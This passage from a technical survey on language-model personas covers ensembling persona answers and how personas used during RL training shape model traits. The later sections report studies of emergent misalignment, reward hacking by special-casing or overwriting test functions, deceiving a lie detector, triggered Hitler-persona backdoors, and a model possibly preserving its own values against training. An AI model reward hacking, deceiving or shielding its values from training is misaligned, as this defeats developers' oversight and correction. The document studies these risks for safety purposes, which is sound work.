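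It may be possible to combine PerMix-RLVR with UpSkill's bonus. PerMix-RLVR has no reward for keeping personas apart, so a longer training run could gradually make them alike. The bonus might prevent this, but it would also reward catchphrases, so it would need a check on the mathematical approach or on which problems each persona solves. None of these studies tests this combination.

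## Combining the outputs of several personas at inference

A user who asks one question under five personas gets five answers and has to turn them into one result. The best method depends on the task, and each method requires personas with different properties.

| Method | Where it works | What the personas must provide |
|---|---|---|
| A checker accepts any correct answer | Code with tests, proofs that a program can verify | At least one correct answer. Wrong ones cost only compute. |
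| Majority vote | Questions with one short answer | A correct answer that is more common than any wrong one |
| A judge selects one answer | Short answers that no program can check | At least one correct answer, with reasoning that the judge can recognize as better |
| A model writes a synthesis | Reports, plans and advice | Useful points that the other answers lack, and few convincing errors |
| A report leaves the disagreement standing | Questions of value or opinion | Positions that people really hold, and their reasons |

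### Why variety can hurt a vote

Suppose five personas attempt a problem with one tempting wrong answer, so that each gives either that answer or the correct one. If each persona is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

The terms cover three, four and five correct answers. If the errors are fully correlated, all five personas always agree and the vote is no more accurate than a single persona. The next table compares the vote with a checker, which needs only one of the five answers to be correct.

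| Accuracy of each persona | Method | Fully correlated | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Vote | 60% | 68% |
| 60% | Checker | 60% | 99% |
| 40% | Vote | 40% | 32% |
| 40% | Checker | 40% | 92% |

Independence between the personas' answers makes a vote more likely to select the answer they favor, which raises accuracy if that answer is correct and lowers it otherwise. With a checker, independence helps in both cases. Personas or mode-conditioning can therefore raise pass@k while lowering voting accuracy on the same problems.

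The threshold is 50% only because all the wrong answers here are the same. If every wrong answer were different, the correct one would win whenever at least two of the five personas gave it. At 40% accuracy, that happens 66% of the time. Voting therefore works better when the personas make different mistakes, even if each persona is usually wrong.

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* shows that as the number of attempts under one prompt grows, the vote settles on the model's most common answer to each question. In its tests of 13 models, the share of grade-school mathematics problems with at least one correct answer rose from 34.3% for one attempt to 54.4% for 30, but voting captured almost none of that gain. The scores are low because most of the models had to answer before explaining their reasoning. Personas could in principle improve the vote by making the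 correct answer more common, but they could also make it less common.

Averaging numerical estimates has a similar limit. On rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities, errors shared by all of a model's attempts made up about 87% of the squared error, so averaging reduced the error by only about 6%.

### When voting backfires

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often a vote over repeated samples does worse than a single attempt. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each of 198 graduate-level science questions 64 times, without personas. Voting lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, but it raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

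Both results can hold because the losses are more common but smaller. Suppose a model answers six questions correctly 20% of the time each, favoring one wrong option on each, and four questions correctly 60% of the time each. A large vote lowers accuracy on the first six to 0% and raises it on the other four to 100%. Most questions get worse, but average accuracy rises from 36% to 40%. Voting can therefore still be useful on a large set of questions, but it is risky to rely on for one hard question.

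Agreement among the attempts poorly predicted whether the most common answer was correct. When at least three quarters of the attempts agreed, that answer was correct 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama, and Llama's rate is barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Stopping early when the first few attempts agreed used less compute but did not improve accuracy.

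### Thirty-one personas judging stories

In *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction*, Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026) combined answers from different personas by vote. Each question gives a story and asks which of two others is more similar to it. The researchers wrote or generated 31 personas, of which 18 were practitioners with a particular way of interpreting texts, such as a psychoanalyst or a postcolonial critic, and 13 were lay people, such as a taxi driver or a pirate. Three models answered each question under every persona, giving 93 votes per question.

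The vote was right on 70.25% of the 400 test questions. The researchers compared the two groups on the 200 development questions:

| Group | Average individual accuracy | Correlation between errors | Accuracy of the group's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioners | 71.0% | 0.39 | 76.0% |
| Lay people | 71.7% | 0.46 | 75.3% |

The practitioners did worse than the lay people individually but better when pooled. Upravitelev and colleagues attribute this to the practitioners' less correlated errors, which fits the voting example. The lower correlation is better supported than the advantage in the vote, because the two votes differed by only one or two questions out of 200 and there were more practitioners than lay people. When the researchers drew 13 practitioners at random, their votes averaged 75.8%.

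The researchers also searched for the best subset of eight personas, which scored 82.0% in development but 70.5% on the test, one question more than the full vote. There are about 7.9 million ways to choose eight personas from 31, so some subsets will fit the 200 development questions by luck. The full vote also fell, from 75.8% to 70.25%, so the test questions were probably harder, but the selected subset's score fell about twice as much. Researchers who select personas by their results need a separate set of questions to measure the gain.

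At least one persona was right on 97% to 99.8% of the development questions, depending on the model. But each question had two options, so 31 random guesses would almost always include the correct one. The model with the 99.8% figure, gpt-oss-20b, had the least accurate vote among its personas, at about 60%. The main results don't include a vote among the same number of attempts without personas, so it isn't clear how much the personas contributed.

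### DIPPER: choosing prompts for a vote

Hu, Lau and colleagues (2024), in *Dipper*, choose a set of prompts that are accurate individually and different from one another. Their method, DIPPER, mostly uses strategy instructions, although one of the seven starting examples asks the model to answer as a scientist would. It has three stages:

1. GPT-4o reads the seven examples and writes 200 more prompts.
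2. A selection program takes the prompt that scores best on 20 development problems. It then repeatedly adds the prompt that most increases a combined score for accuracy and variety.
3. The model answers under each chosen prompt, and a majority vote or a separate scoring model picks the final answer.

The combined score is

log det(RRᵀ) + α Σ u

Each row of R is the embedding of one prompt, scaled to length 1. The variable u is a prompt's accuracy on the development problems, and α sets the weight given to accuracy. The determinant is the squared volume that the embeddings span, so it is near zero when two of them are almost the same. For two prompts with cosine similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s². Reducing s from 0.9 to 0.5 raises its logarithm from −1.66 to −0.29. With α = 10, that increase would offset a loss of about 14 percentage points in the two prompts' combined accuracy.

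The first experiment used the seven examples without any selection. On 480 competition problems, a vote across the seven prompts was right 57.31% of the time, compared with 55.76% for seven plain attempts. A vote among seven attempts with just one of these prompts averaged 56.55%. About half of the gain therefore came from better prompts and the other half, only three or four problems, from mixing them.

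The full method did better, raising accuracy from 45.4% to 49.3% for Qwen3-0.6B and from 51.7% to 54.5% for Qwen3-1.7B with nine attempts. The accuracy estimates used for the selection are rough, since the estimate for a prompt with 50% accuracy has a standard error of about 11 percentage points on 20 problems.

The advantage disappeared in a later test on models that reason at length before answering. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (Zhang, Shang et al., 2026) used DIPPER as a baseline on six mathematics benchmarks. For Qwen3-1.7B, pass@4 (the share of problems solved by at least one of four attempts) averaged 61.1% with both DIPPER and plain sampling. For Qwen3-4B, it averaged 71.4% with DIPPER and 72.4% with plain sampling. The test didn't measure accuracy after voting, but single-attempt accuracy hardly changed either. Perhaps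 a model that can reason for thousands of tokens already tries several approaches in one attempt, so an instruction at the start makes less difference.

### PoTRE: different procedures and a judge

*PoTRE* combines four agents that differ in procedure more than in persona. One drafts an answer and revises it in response to criticism, another plans before solving, a third generates eight candidates and picks one, and the last reasons step by step in a single pass. A final model then combines the four results differently depending on the task. For short questions it selects an answer, for long reports it merges the best parts, and for visual puzzles it checks the proposed solutions against the worked examples.

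The study also compares three ways of combining answers, using the same Gemini 3 Flash answers for each. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, a majority vote scored 38.1%, a model told to summarize the answers and give the best one scored 39.4%, and *PoTRE*'s selection prompt scored 39.8%. The differences were much larger on financial reports, where the methods scored 0.13, 0.24 and 0.35, in the same order. Long reports are rarely identical, so a majority vote has few matching answers to count.

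A judge can choose a correct answer that a vote would reject. On 170 of the exam questions, one agent was right but a wrong answer had more support, and the judge chose the correct answer in 56 of these. But its total lead over the vote was only about 42 questions, so it must have done worse than the vote on some of the others. When all four agents disagreed, one of them was right 20.7% of the time, but the judge was right only 5.8% of the time, about what it would get by picking at random among the four answers. When all four agreed, their answer was right only about half the time.

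Removing the planning agent cut token use by about 85% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of 120 visual puzzles, and accuracy rose from 38.3% to 39.2%. That rise is a single puzzle, so the evidence for the token saving is much stronger than the evidence for the accuracy gain. *PoTRE*'s explanation is that extra answers can distract the final model. But removing the agent that generates eight candidates lowered accuracy to 35.0%.

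On Humanity's Last Exam, removing the step-by-step agent instead gave the highest score. The researchers compared these smaller systems on the same questions they used to report results, so part of the best system's lead may be due to luck, as with the subset of eight personas.

### Comparisons with plain sampling

Few studies directly compare written personas with an equal number of plain attempts. In *MARS*, described earlier, giving reviewers roles barely improved the results. Most of the other evidence comes from studies of strategy instructions and different procedures.

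In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) had gpt-oss-120b attempt each of 50 olympiad-level problems eight times, then took a vote that gave more weight to confident attempts.

| Prompts for the eight attempts | Problems solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| All ordinary | 39.3 (average of 21 runs) |
| Five ordinary, three with strategies | 40 |
| Three ordinary, five with strategies | 40 |
| Two ordinary, six with strategies | 38 |
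| All "small cases first" | 37 |
| All "work backwards" | 39 |
| All "classify, then solve" | 36 |

Mixing strategies brought no visible gain in Nitarach's table, probably because the strategies were weaker than the ordinary prompt when used alone, so any benefit from making different errors had to make up for making more errors. Nitarach concludes that more diversity makes performance worse, but the table doesn't establish this, because the ordinary runs had a standard deviation of 1.7 problems and each mixture ran only once.

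The paper also presents a negative correlation between attempts as evidence that varied prompts had nothing left to improve, but the estimate can't support that conclusion. The formula used gives −1/(N − 1) for any problem with both correct and wrong attempts out of N, so with eight attempts the result for such a problem is always −0.143.

Varied prompts seem more useful when each has its own job. In *PoTRE*, four agents with separate jobs scored 39.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, slightly above the 38.9% scored by four plain attempts at different temperatures with the same final model, but the agents used about twice as many tokens. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports a clearer benefit for judging proofs. Twelve prompts, each checking a different aspect of a proof, were more accurate and more consistent than the best single prompt used 12 times. This comparison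 favored the single prompt, because the researchers chose its voting threshold after seeing the results.

Coverage can improve too, if the strategies fit the problem. In *Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a list of different solution outlines and another carries out each one. This raised pass@64 by up to 6.7 points over repeated sampling with the same number of attempts. Training the first model to write better outlines increased the largest gain to 13.4 points.

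Writing the outlines together lets the model avoid repeating itself. If five attempts each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41% if they are independent and 50% if no two ever succeed on the same occasion. The 50% figure is an ideal case, and the second model sometimes ignores its outline. The result also depends on having a checker, because any vote would reject the correct answer from a strategy that succeeds once in 64 attempts.

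### Comparisons with ensembles of different models

Different models might seem likelier than personas to make different mistakes, but their errors are often strongly correlated as well:

- *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) combined three models that were each right about 82% of the time. Independent errors would have raised the vote to about 91%. The actual gain was one point, because the correlations between their errors were 0.53 to 0.69.
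- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.
- In *Multi-agent Scaling*, mixed teams did not beat their strongest member on questions with discrete answers. On numerical estimates, a team of five models did.

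Choosing models for their differences helps somewhat. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), ensembles selected for diversity gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable ensembles on all ten benchmarks, and more correct ones on nine. On the WorldSense benchmark, they gave 3.2 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 4.6 for the others.

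Models from the same family tend to share errors. *Hidden Clones* (2026) therefore takes a vote within each family and then a vote between families, so that five similar models don't dominate the result. The same method would suit personas, since 31 personas on one model have even more in common than models from one family.

The narrative-similarity study is one of the few to combine personas with several models. On the development questions, the vote across personas reached 74.3% with Qwen3-14B, 74.5% with Gemma 3 27B and 60.8% with gpt-oss-20b. Combining all 93 votes reached 75.8%, about three questions better than Gemma alone, even though a third of the votes came from the weakest model. In a small panel, two personas with correlated errors can also decide the result. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, the advocate and the domain expert made such similar errors that they could outvote the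 skeptic even when the skeptic had noticed something useful.

### Questions of value and opinion

Personas widen the range of opinions a model expresses. *More Is Not More* (2026) found this in all seven models it tested, with most of the gain coming from a single sentence about the persona's occupation. A wide range is enough for listing arguments to consider, but it doesn't show how many people hold each view.

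Simulated groups tend to be too uniform. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) reports that models overestimate how common the main opinion is within a group. This error can reverse the result of a vote. Suppose 70% of a city's residents belong to one group and 30% to another, and 55% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller want to close the city center to cars. Total support is 0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 41.5%. If every persona gives the majority view of its group, simulated support is 70%.

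In a large study cited in *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026), simulated versions of real people varied less than the people themselves on 154 of 164 outcomes, and their answers correlated with those of their real counterparts at only about 0.2. Simulation quality also differs between groups. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that models described nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas in less varied and more stereotyped language than some other groups. On a survey of opinions, however, the simulated answers were closest to real ones for Black personas and furthest for White ones, so stereotyped language and inaccurate opinions don't always occur together.

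*Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) reports that personas can bring a model's answers closer to real distributions of opinion, but warns against treating a persona as a real individual. Researchers making claims about a population still need survey data to check the result.

Averaging the outputs of several personas loses information, even when each persona is accurate. On a scale from 1 to 5, a group evenly split between 1 and 5 has the same average as one in which everyone chooses 3. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) describes a related failure in which models' average answer can match that of real people while their answers vary much too little. Letting the personas debate first may make this worse. Earlier work cited in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) found that simulated partisans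 drifted towards the underlying model's position, whichever side they had been given.

The same problem arises in the story judgments, a task that appears to have correct answers. The feminist critic and the gender analyst were among the least accurate personas. They may have focused on features irrelevant to the question, or they may have given reasonable readings that the answer key leaves out. The second explanation is possible because the human annotators' own agreement was only 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Voting would discard those readings in either case. A report that gives each position with its reasons would let readers judge them, as long as it doesn't present the number of personas on each side as a measure of public support.

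## How a persona used in training affects the model's traits

A program that checks math answers gives a correct solution the same reward whether the model wrote it as a patient teacher or as someone who would cheat to win. But the update acts on the whole rollout, so it may reinforce the persona's attitudes along with the mathematics. A habit of starting with definitions does little harm if the model picks it up. A willingness to break rules is more serious, because the model could carry it into work unrelated to the training tasks.

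The persona's traits might spread, so that a model rewarded for correct answers in a ruthless voice becomes somewhat ruthless under the plain prompt too. Or they might stay with the persona, because the model can produce a ruthless character when the prompt specifies one without changing how it behaves without the persona prompt.

The more likely outcome depends largely on whether the persona is still in the prompt when the training algorithm computes the update. Suppose a response contains a boastful word to which the model gives a probability of 0.70 with the persona and 0.02 without it. When a model learns to imitate a fixed response, training raises a word's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the word's current probability. This factor is 0.30 with the persona in the prompt and 0.98 without it, and in the second case the update acts directly on the model's policy without the persona.

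### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out a theory from Anthropic that predicts both outcomes, each under different conditions. On this theory, a language model learns in pre-training to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and robots from stories. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to. The theory predicts that training on a prompt x and response y makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would write y in reply to x.

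The theory's main support is a finding known as emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to insert security holes into code without telling the user. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. According to the theory, a person who secretly sabotages someone's code is probably malicious in other ways, so the training makes the Assistant malicious in general. If the user in the training examples asks for insecure code, writing it is only evidence of following instructions, and most of the broader misbehavior disappears. Marks and colleagues compare the difference to that between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

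When training on a narrow task makes GPT-4o misaligned, one of the model's internal features becomes more active. The same feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it makes the model behave worse, and weakening it makes the model behave better.

The theory predicts that if the persona remains in the prompt during the update, the traits will stay tied to it, because the response looks like the Assistant playing a role as asked. If the persona is removed from the prompt before the update, the same response looks like something the Assistant would write unasked, so the traits should also appear when the persona is absent.

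### Keeping the prompt: inoculation

Two teams tested the first prediction at about the same time with a method called inoculation prompting. The method is used with training data that contain examples of something useful together with an unwanted trait. Researchers add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted trait, then remove the instruction when they use the model.

In its simplest experiment, *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) trained GPT-4.1 on solutions to grade-school mathematics problems written in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary training, the model used both Spanish and capitals in unrelated conversations. When the training prompts included the sentence "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals. Training prompts that asked for capitals had the reverse effect.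 The Spanish prompt also weakened GPT-4.1's use of capitals, although this did not happen with a smaller Qwen model.

The same team then tried to prevent emergent misalignment from three datasets: insecure code, examples of reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task), and answers expressing odd tastes in art and music. Training on each one made GPT-4.1 broadly misaligned. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the misalignment in each case. The models still learned the narrow behaviors, which the prompt didn't describe. For instance, they wrote insecure code after training even without the added sentence.

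The content of the training prompt matters, beyond the fact that it differs from the test prompt. A prompt about writing code that didn't mention the flaws gave no protection, and neither did a meaningless string. In one experiment that comes close to testing personas, Tan and colleagues first taught a 7-billion-parameter model that Alice writes in capitals and Bob writes in Spanish. They then trained it on Spanish text in capitals, with either "You are Alice" or "You are Bob" in the prompt. The Bob prompt worked about as well as an explicit request for Spanish, but the Alice prompt was clearly less effective than a request for capitals. A persona's name can therefore keep a trait from spreading if the model already associates the two, though not reliably.

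In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) measured whether models still learn the useful part of flawed data. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model entirely on programs that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its answer. When the training prompts asked for such programs, the model later wrote more correct solutions and fewer hard-coded ones than after ordinary training. With two of the four prompts, it also did better than before training, probably because the flawed programs still taught it correct syntax and how to follow instructions. The method also reduced flattery of users, harassing language and reliance on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews.

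Prompts that more strongly produced the unwanted behavior before training generally gave more protection against it. Across prompts, the correlation between the strength of this effect and the protection was 0.57 for hard-coding (in a different model, Mixtral), 0.57 for flattery, 0.69 for harassment and 0.90 for the misleading cue. This suggests that a persona the model plays convincingly will contain its traits better than one it mostly ignores. But small changes in wording had large effects. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" protected against flattery, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt much less effective.

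Both papers used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates fixed responses. Wichers and colleagues saw signs that the protection weakens with longer training, which is a concern for reinforcement learning because its runs can last thousands of steps.

### What stays behind the prompt

An inoculated model can still show the trait when something in the prompt resembles its training. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) demonstrated this with a dataset that mixes 3,000 harmless examples with 90 questions whose answers match Hitler's biography, such as a favorite composer. The 90 answers all use an unusual format, and a model trained on the mixture takes on Hitler's identity when a question asks for that format. The researchers trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" and left out one in which the method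 had failed. All the tests in the table asked for the unusual format.

| Training and test prompt | Gives its name as Hitler | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No inoculation, no system prompt | 31% | 11% |
| Inoculation, no system prompt | Almost never | 6% |
| Inoculation, training instruction restored | Nearly 100% | 13% |

Restoring the instruction made the Hitler persona far more common than it had been without inoculation. "When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought out the persona, in up to 90% of responses from some copies of the model and in none from others. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought it out to some extent, which is hard to explain if the model had learned a sensible rule about when to play a part. The model seems to have responded partly to the wording of the instruction, regardless of its meaning. A second instruction, about answering as a well-known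 person from the 20th century might, suppressed the persona in every copy, and only very similar prompts brought it back.

Harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" could also bring back misalignment in a model trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. The truth-seeking prompt had no such effect on the original model or on a model trained on secure code.

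Mixing ordinary examples into the training data can hide a trait that the other examples teach. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to ordinary prompts were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3% when the prompt asked for an answer in the form of a code template. In mixed groups of persona and plain rollouts, the plain rollouts might similarly keep the trait out of the model's default behavior, while prompts that resemble the persona could still bring it out.

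These experiments mostly used responses that the trained model had not written itself, whereas in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own. To see whether this matters, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly under a prompt that asked for wrong answers, then asked it unrelated questions under the same prompt. The model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own responses and 21.6% if it had trained on Qwen3-32B's. After training on its own responses, it gave no misaligned answers under prompts that were similar but not identical. Training on its own responses also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B. In a further experiment, including the reasoning that led to each response reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

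### Removing the prompt: the perfect-labels experiment

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, tested the effect of removing the added text before training. GPT-4o-mini wrote solutions to coding problems, each of which came with several tests, one of them wrong. The system prompt told it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its program, and 28% of its solutions did so. To build a training set with no such solutions, the researchers sampled ten attempts per problem, picked honest ones, filtered out any remaining cheats and checked the set by hand. The final set contained only 146 examples.

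Training on these honest solutions with the original prompt made the model cheat less, but removing the encouragement from the prompt during training made it cheat significantly more than before on new problems of the same kind.

The likely cause is the reasoning that preceded the programs. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. In some, the model considered a special case before writing an honest program. These thoughts are a natural response to the encouragement in the prompt, but without that encouragement, training on them teaches the model to think about the tests unprompted and sometimes to act on those thoughts.

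Part of the effect could also come from subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through text that shows no sign of it. This happens mainly between models with the same origin. To check, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. Cheating rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had both cheated a lot to begin with. But every model cheated more after training without the encouragement than after training with it, so a signal that only GPT-4o-mini could pick up doesn't explain the whole result. The researchers did not train on the programs without the reasoning, which would have been the clearest test of whether the reasoning was responsible.

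Azarbal and colleagues also report that training on honest solutions, with the encouragement to cheat removed from the prompt, produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on only cheating solutions. This comparison is less striking than it sounds, because the ordinary training kept the encouragement in the prompt, which would have acted as an inoculation and reduced the cheating.

### Reversing the contrast: recontextualization

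*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* describes a method in which the model writes responses under a prompt that discourages a kind of misbehavior, and is then trained on them as replies to a prompt that permits it. The reasoning is that if removing encouragement to cheat before the update makes cheating spread, removing a request for honesty might do the same for honesty. The paper reports that this kept models from learning four unwanted behaviors: chasing the grading criteria at the expense of a good answer, special-casing code to pass wrong tests, overwriting the function that evaluates the code, and flattering users.

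For personas, this suggests sampling responses with a prompt for a scrupulous character, then training the model on them without a persona prompt, or even with a prompt for an unscrupulous character. The drawback is that the model trains on responses that don't quite match their prompts. In some of the team's experiments, the model became slightly worse at following precise instructions.

The team's early experiments with GRPO show why such gains should be interpreted with caution. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a reward that favored lies as long as a weak lie detector missed them. Recontextualization, which here meant asking for honesty during sampling and removing or reversing that request for the update, reduced deception. But the importance ratios between the two prompts often fell outside GRPO's clipping limits, so many responses dropped out of the update and all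 learning slowed. Random changes of prompt reduced deception about as much. With a much better lie detector, ordinary training did better than recontextualization.

In the same experiments, prompting the model to lie during both sampling and updating did not protect it the way inoculation does in supervised fine-tuning. One plausible reason is that the responses in fine-tuning are fixed, so the prompt changes only what the model learns from them. In reinforcement learning, the prompt also makes the unwanted behavior more common in the rollouts, so there is more of it for the reward to reinforce. Keeping a persona in the prompt during reinforcement learning has both effects.

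### Reward hacking and misalignment in reinforcement learning

The best-known evidence from reinforcement learning itself comes from Anthropic. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on coding tasks from the company's own training where the models could cheat the grader. As the models learned to cheat, they also became misaligned in unrelated evaluations. The researchers then changed the training prompts to say that this kind of cheating was acceptable, which substantially reduced the broader misalignment, according to Dubiński and colleagues. The models still cheated, so the new prompts changed what else they learned from cheating.

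The problem sometimes remained even when a model did well on standard tests. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found a model that, after further training on human feedback, was misaligned only in some contexts. Dubiński and colleagues suspect that inoculation could leave similar misalignment in models that companies release, although their experiments were small and artificial.

Attempts to reproduce Anthropic's result on open models in 2026 have had mixed success. Models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families learned to cheat in most runs, but broad misalignment appeared only in some runs and tests. When a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model was trained with six versions of the prompt, misalignment on two of the tests was highest with versions that allowed or requested cheating, which is the reverse of what inoculation predicts. The differences were uncertain, and open models may represent the Assistant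 less strongly as a character, leaving less for the prompt to protect. Still, reframing the prompt can't be relied on to work in every training setup.

### Motives and actions

Some alignment researchers draw the wider conclusion from these findings that, during reinforcement learning, the model tries different motives as well as different actions. By a motive they mean a high-level internal feature that helps determine what the model writes, belongs more to the simulated character than to the situation, and partly persists across tasks. They do not claim that the model feels anything.

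Reward constrains a model's actions much more than its motives. Suppose a model negotiates a contract and the reward depends on the terms. Honest cooperation, flattery and veiled threats might all produce the same terms and earn the same reward, so training may reinforce whichever motive happens to be active. These motives would lead to very different behavior in a new setting.

This gap is a danger, but the researchers also see it as an opportunity. If developers forbid a high-reward action, training pushes the model to find a way around the ban. If they change only the motive behind an action, the model can earn just as much reward, so training puts less pressure on it to undo the change. Developers who care only about capability have little reason to shape motives, because a correct answer is equally useful to them whatever motive produced it. If nobody shapes the motives, a sufficiently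 capable model might do so itself, preserving certain values by expressing them in high-reward responses.

On this view, a developer who chooses personas for rollouts is also choosing motives, even if they only wanted different ways to solve a problem.

The same researchers admit that no experiment has yet separated the effect of motives from that of actions. Inoculation partly does so, since the responses are identical and only the prompt differs. But it involves no exploration, and the cue-like effects that Dubiński and colleagues found suggest that the model learns associations with particular words as well as a motive. In the perfect-labels experiment, the final programs were all honest, but the model also learned to write the reasoning, which counts as part of the action in reinforcement learning.

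### Could training create traits that belong to no persona?

The argument about motives and the persona selection model both assume that the model's behavior comes from a character it is simulating. Heavy reinforcement learning may weaken that assumption. A network with random starting parameters can learn to play Go at a superhuman level from reward alone, without any training data about people. Marks and colleagues accept that a much longer phase of reinforcement learning could build goal-directed behavior into a language model in the same way. If that happened, we could infer little about the resulting model from the personas used in training.

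In a less extreme case, a model trained to keep users engaged might learn to switch to whichever character each user responds to. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement, even if none of the characters wanted it. A plain policy that learned from many personas could in principle do the same, changing its manner to suit the grader.

Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect personas to remain important. Training after the first phase may mostly draw out abilities the model already has, and reusing a character is probably easier than building a new source of goals. Studies disagree on the first point, as earlier sections described for mathematics. They also report that the theory didn't seem to predict behavior any worse during 2025, when reinforcement learning grew a great deal, but they didn't measure this.

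One experiment shows that preferences a model learns as the Assistant can also influence what it writes for other speakers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the start of a message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads meant a task the model prefers, and tails meant a harmful one it avoids. When it continued the message, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the model before post-training mostly gave the two outcomes equal chances. Traits learned under a persona might also affect text outside that persona.

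### A worked case: the ruthless competitor

Suppose a developer adds the persona "You are a ruthless competitor who will do anything to finish first" to some rollouts on hard coding problems, and the model finds correct solutions that it misses with the plain prompt. What follows is inference, because none of the experiments above used a set of personas for exploration.

In this example, half of a group's rollouts use the persona and succeed 40% of the time, and the other half are plain and succeed 20% of the time, so the group's mean reward is 0.3. Ruthless reasoning appears in 50% of the persona rollouts and 2% of the plain ones. The table shows the average push that a persona rollout gives to ruthless reasoning under the prompt used in the update. Each rollout's push is its weight times (r − s), where r is 1 if its reasoning is ruthless and 0 if it isn't, and s is the current share of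 ruthless reasoning under that prompt. The weight is the reward minus 0.3 in the first two rows. In the last row, it is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Update | Ruthlessness makes no difference to success | Ruthlessness lowers success from 50% to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Persona kept | 0 | −0.050 |
| Persona removed | +0.048 | −0.002 |
| Persona removed, correct answers only | +0.192 | +0.142 |

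If the persona prompt is kept for the update, training changes how the model responds to that prompt, and it reinforces ruthlessness only if ruthless rollouts earn more reward than the persona's other rollouts. Based on the inoculation papers, the model should show little of this ruthlessness without the prompt, provided that it plays the persona convincingly in training. Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that the ruthlessness may still return when a user mentions competition or asks the model to play a role. The problem is worse if the tests can be cheated, because ruthless rollouts would then earn more reward and the persona would make them more frequent. Anthropic's results suggest that a prompt permitting the cheating limits the wider damage, but the results on open models cast doubt on this.

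Keeping the persona also has a drawback for exploration. If a prompt makes the trait it describes less likely to carry over to the plain policy, an instruction to look for symmetry should do the same to the habit of looking for symmetry. This may be one reason why strategy instructions transferred so little to the plain policy through shared parameters alone. The competitor prompt describes an attitude rather than a method, so any programming skill is more likely to carry over, as the habit of writing insecure code did for Tan and colleagues.

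With the persona removed, the update acts on the plain policy. As with the expert persona's lists of definitions, the pooled baseline reinforces ruthless reasoning in the first column even though that reasoning doesn't help. The persona selection model predicts a more ruthless Assistant. A separate baseline for the persona would lower the first figure to zero and the second to −0.050. The experiments with prompts removed don't test this correction directly, because the fine-tuning experiments had no wrong answers to count against a trait and the GRPO experiments had the clipping problem.

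Removing the persona after filtering is the setup closest to the perfect-labels experiment, and it is how self-distillation from correct persona rollouts works. This setup pushes the model toward the persona's traits most strongly, and the push remains in that direction even when ruthlessness makes the model fail more often. In that case, 37.5% of the correct rollouts still contain ruthless reasoning, compared with 2% under the plain prompt. Based on the experiment with GPT-4o-mini, the plain policy should therefore become more inclined to cheat, even if every program it learned from was honest.

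Filtering the reasoning as well would help with the visible part of the problem, but it might not be enough. Subliminal learning is strongest when both sides are the same model, as the persona and the plain policy are. A persona whose attitudes the developer would be content to see in the finished model would be safer, such as a competitor who is just as determined to win but refuses to cheat.

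## Testing for dispositions shared across all personas

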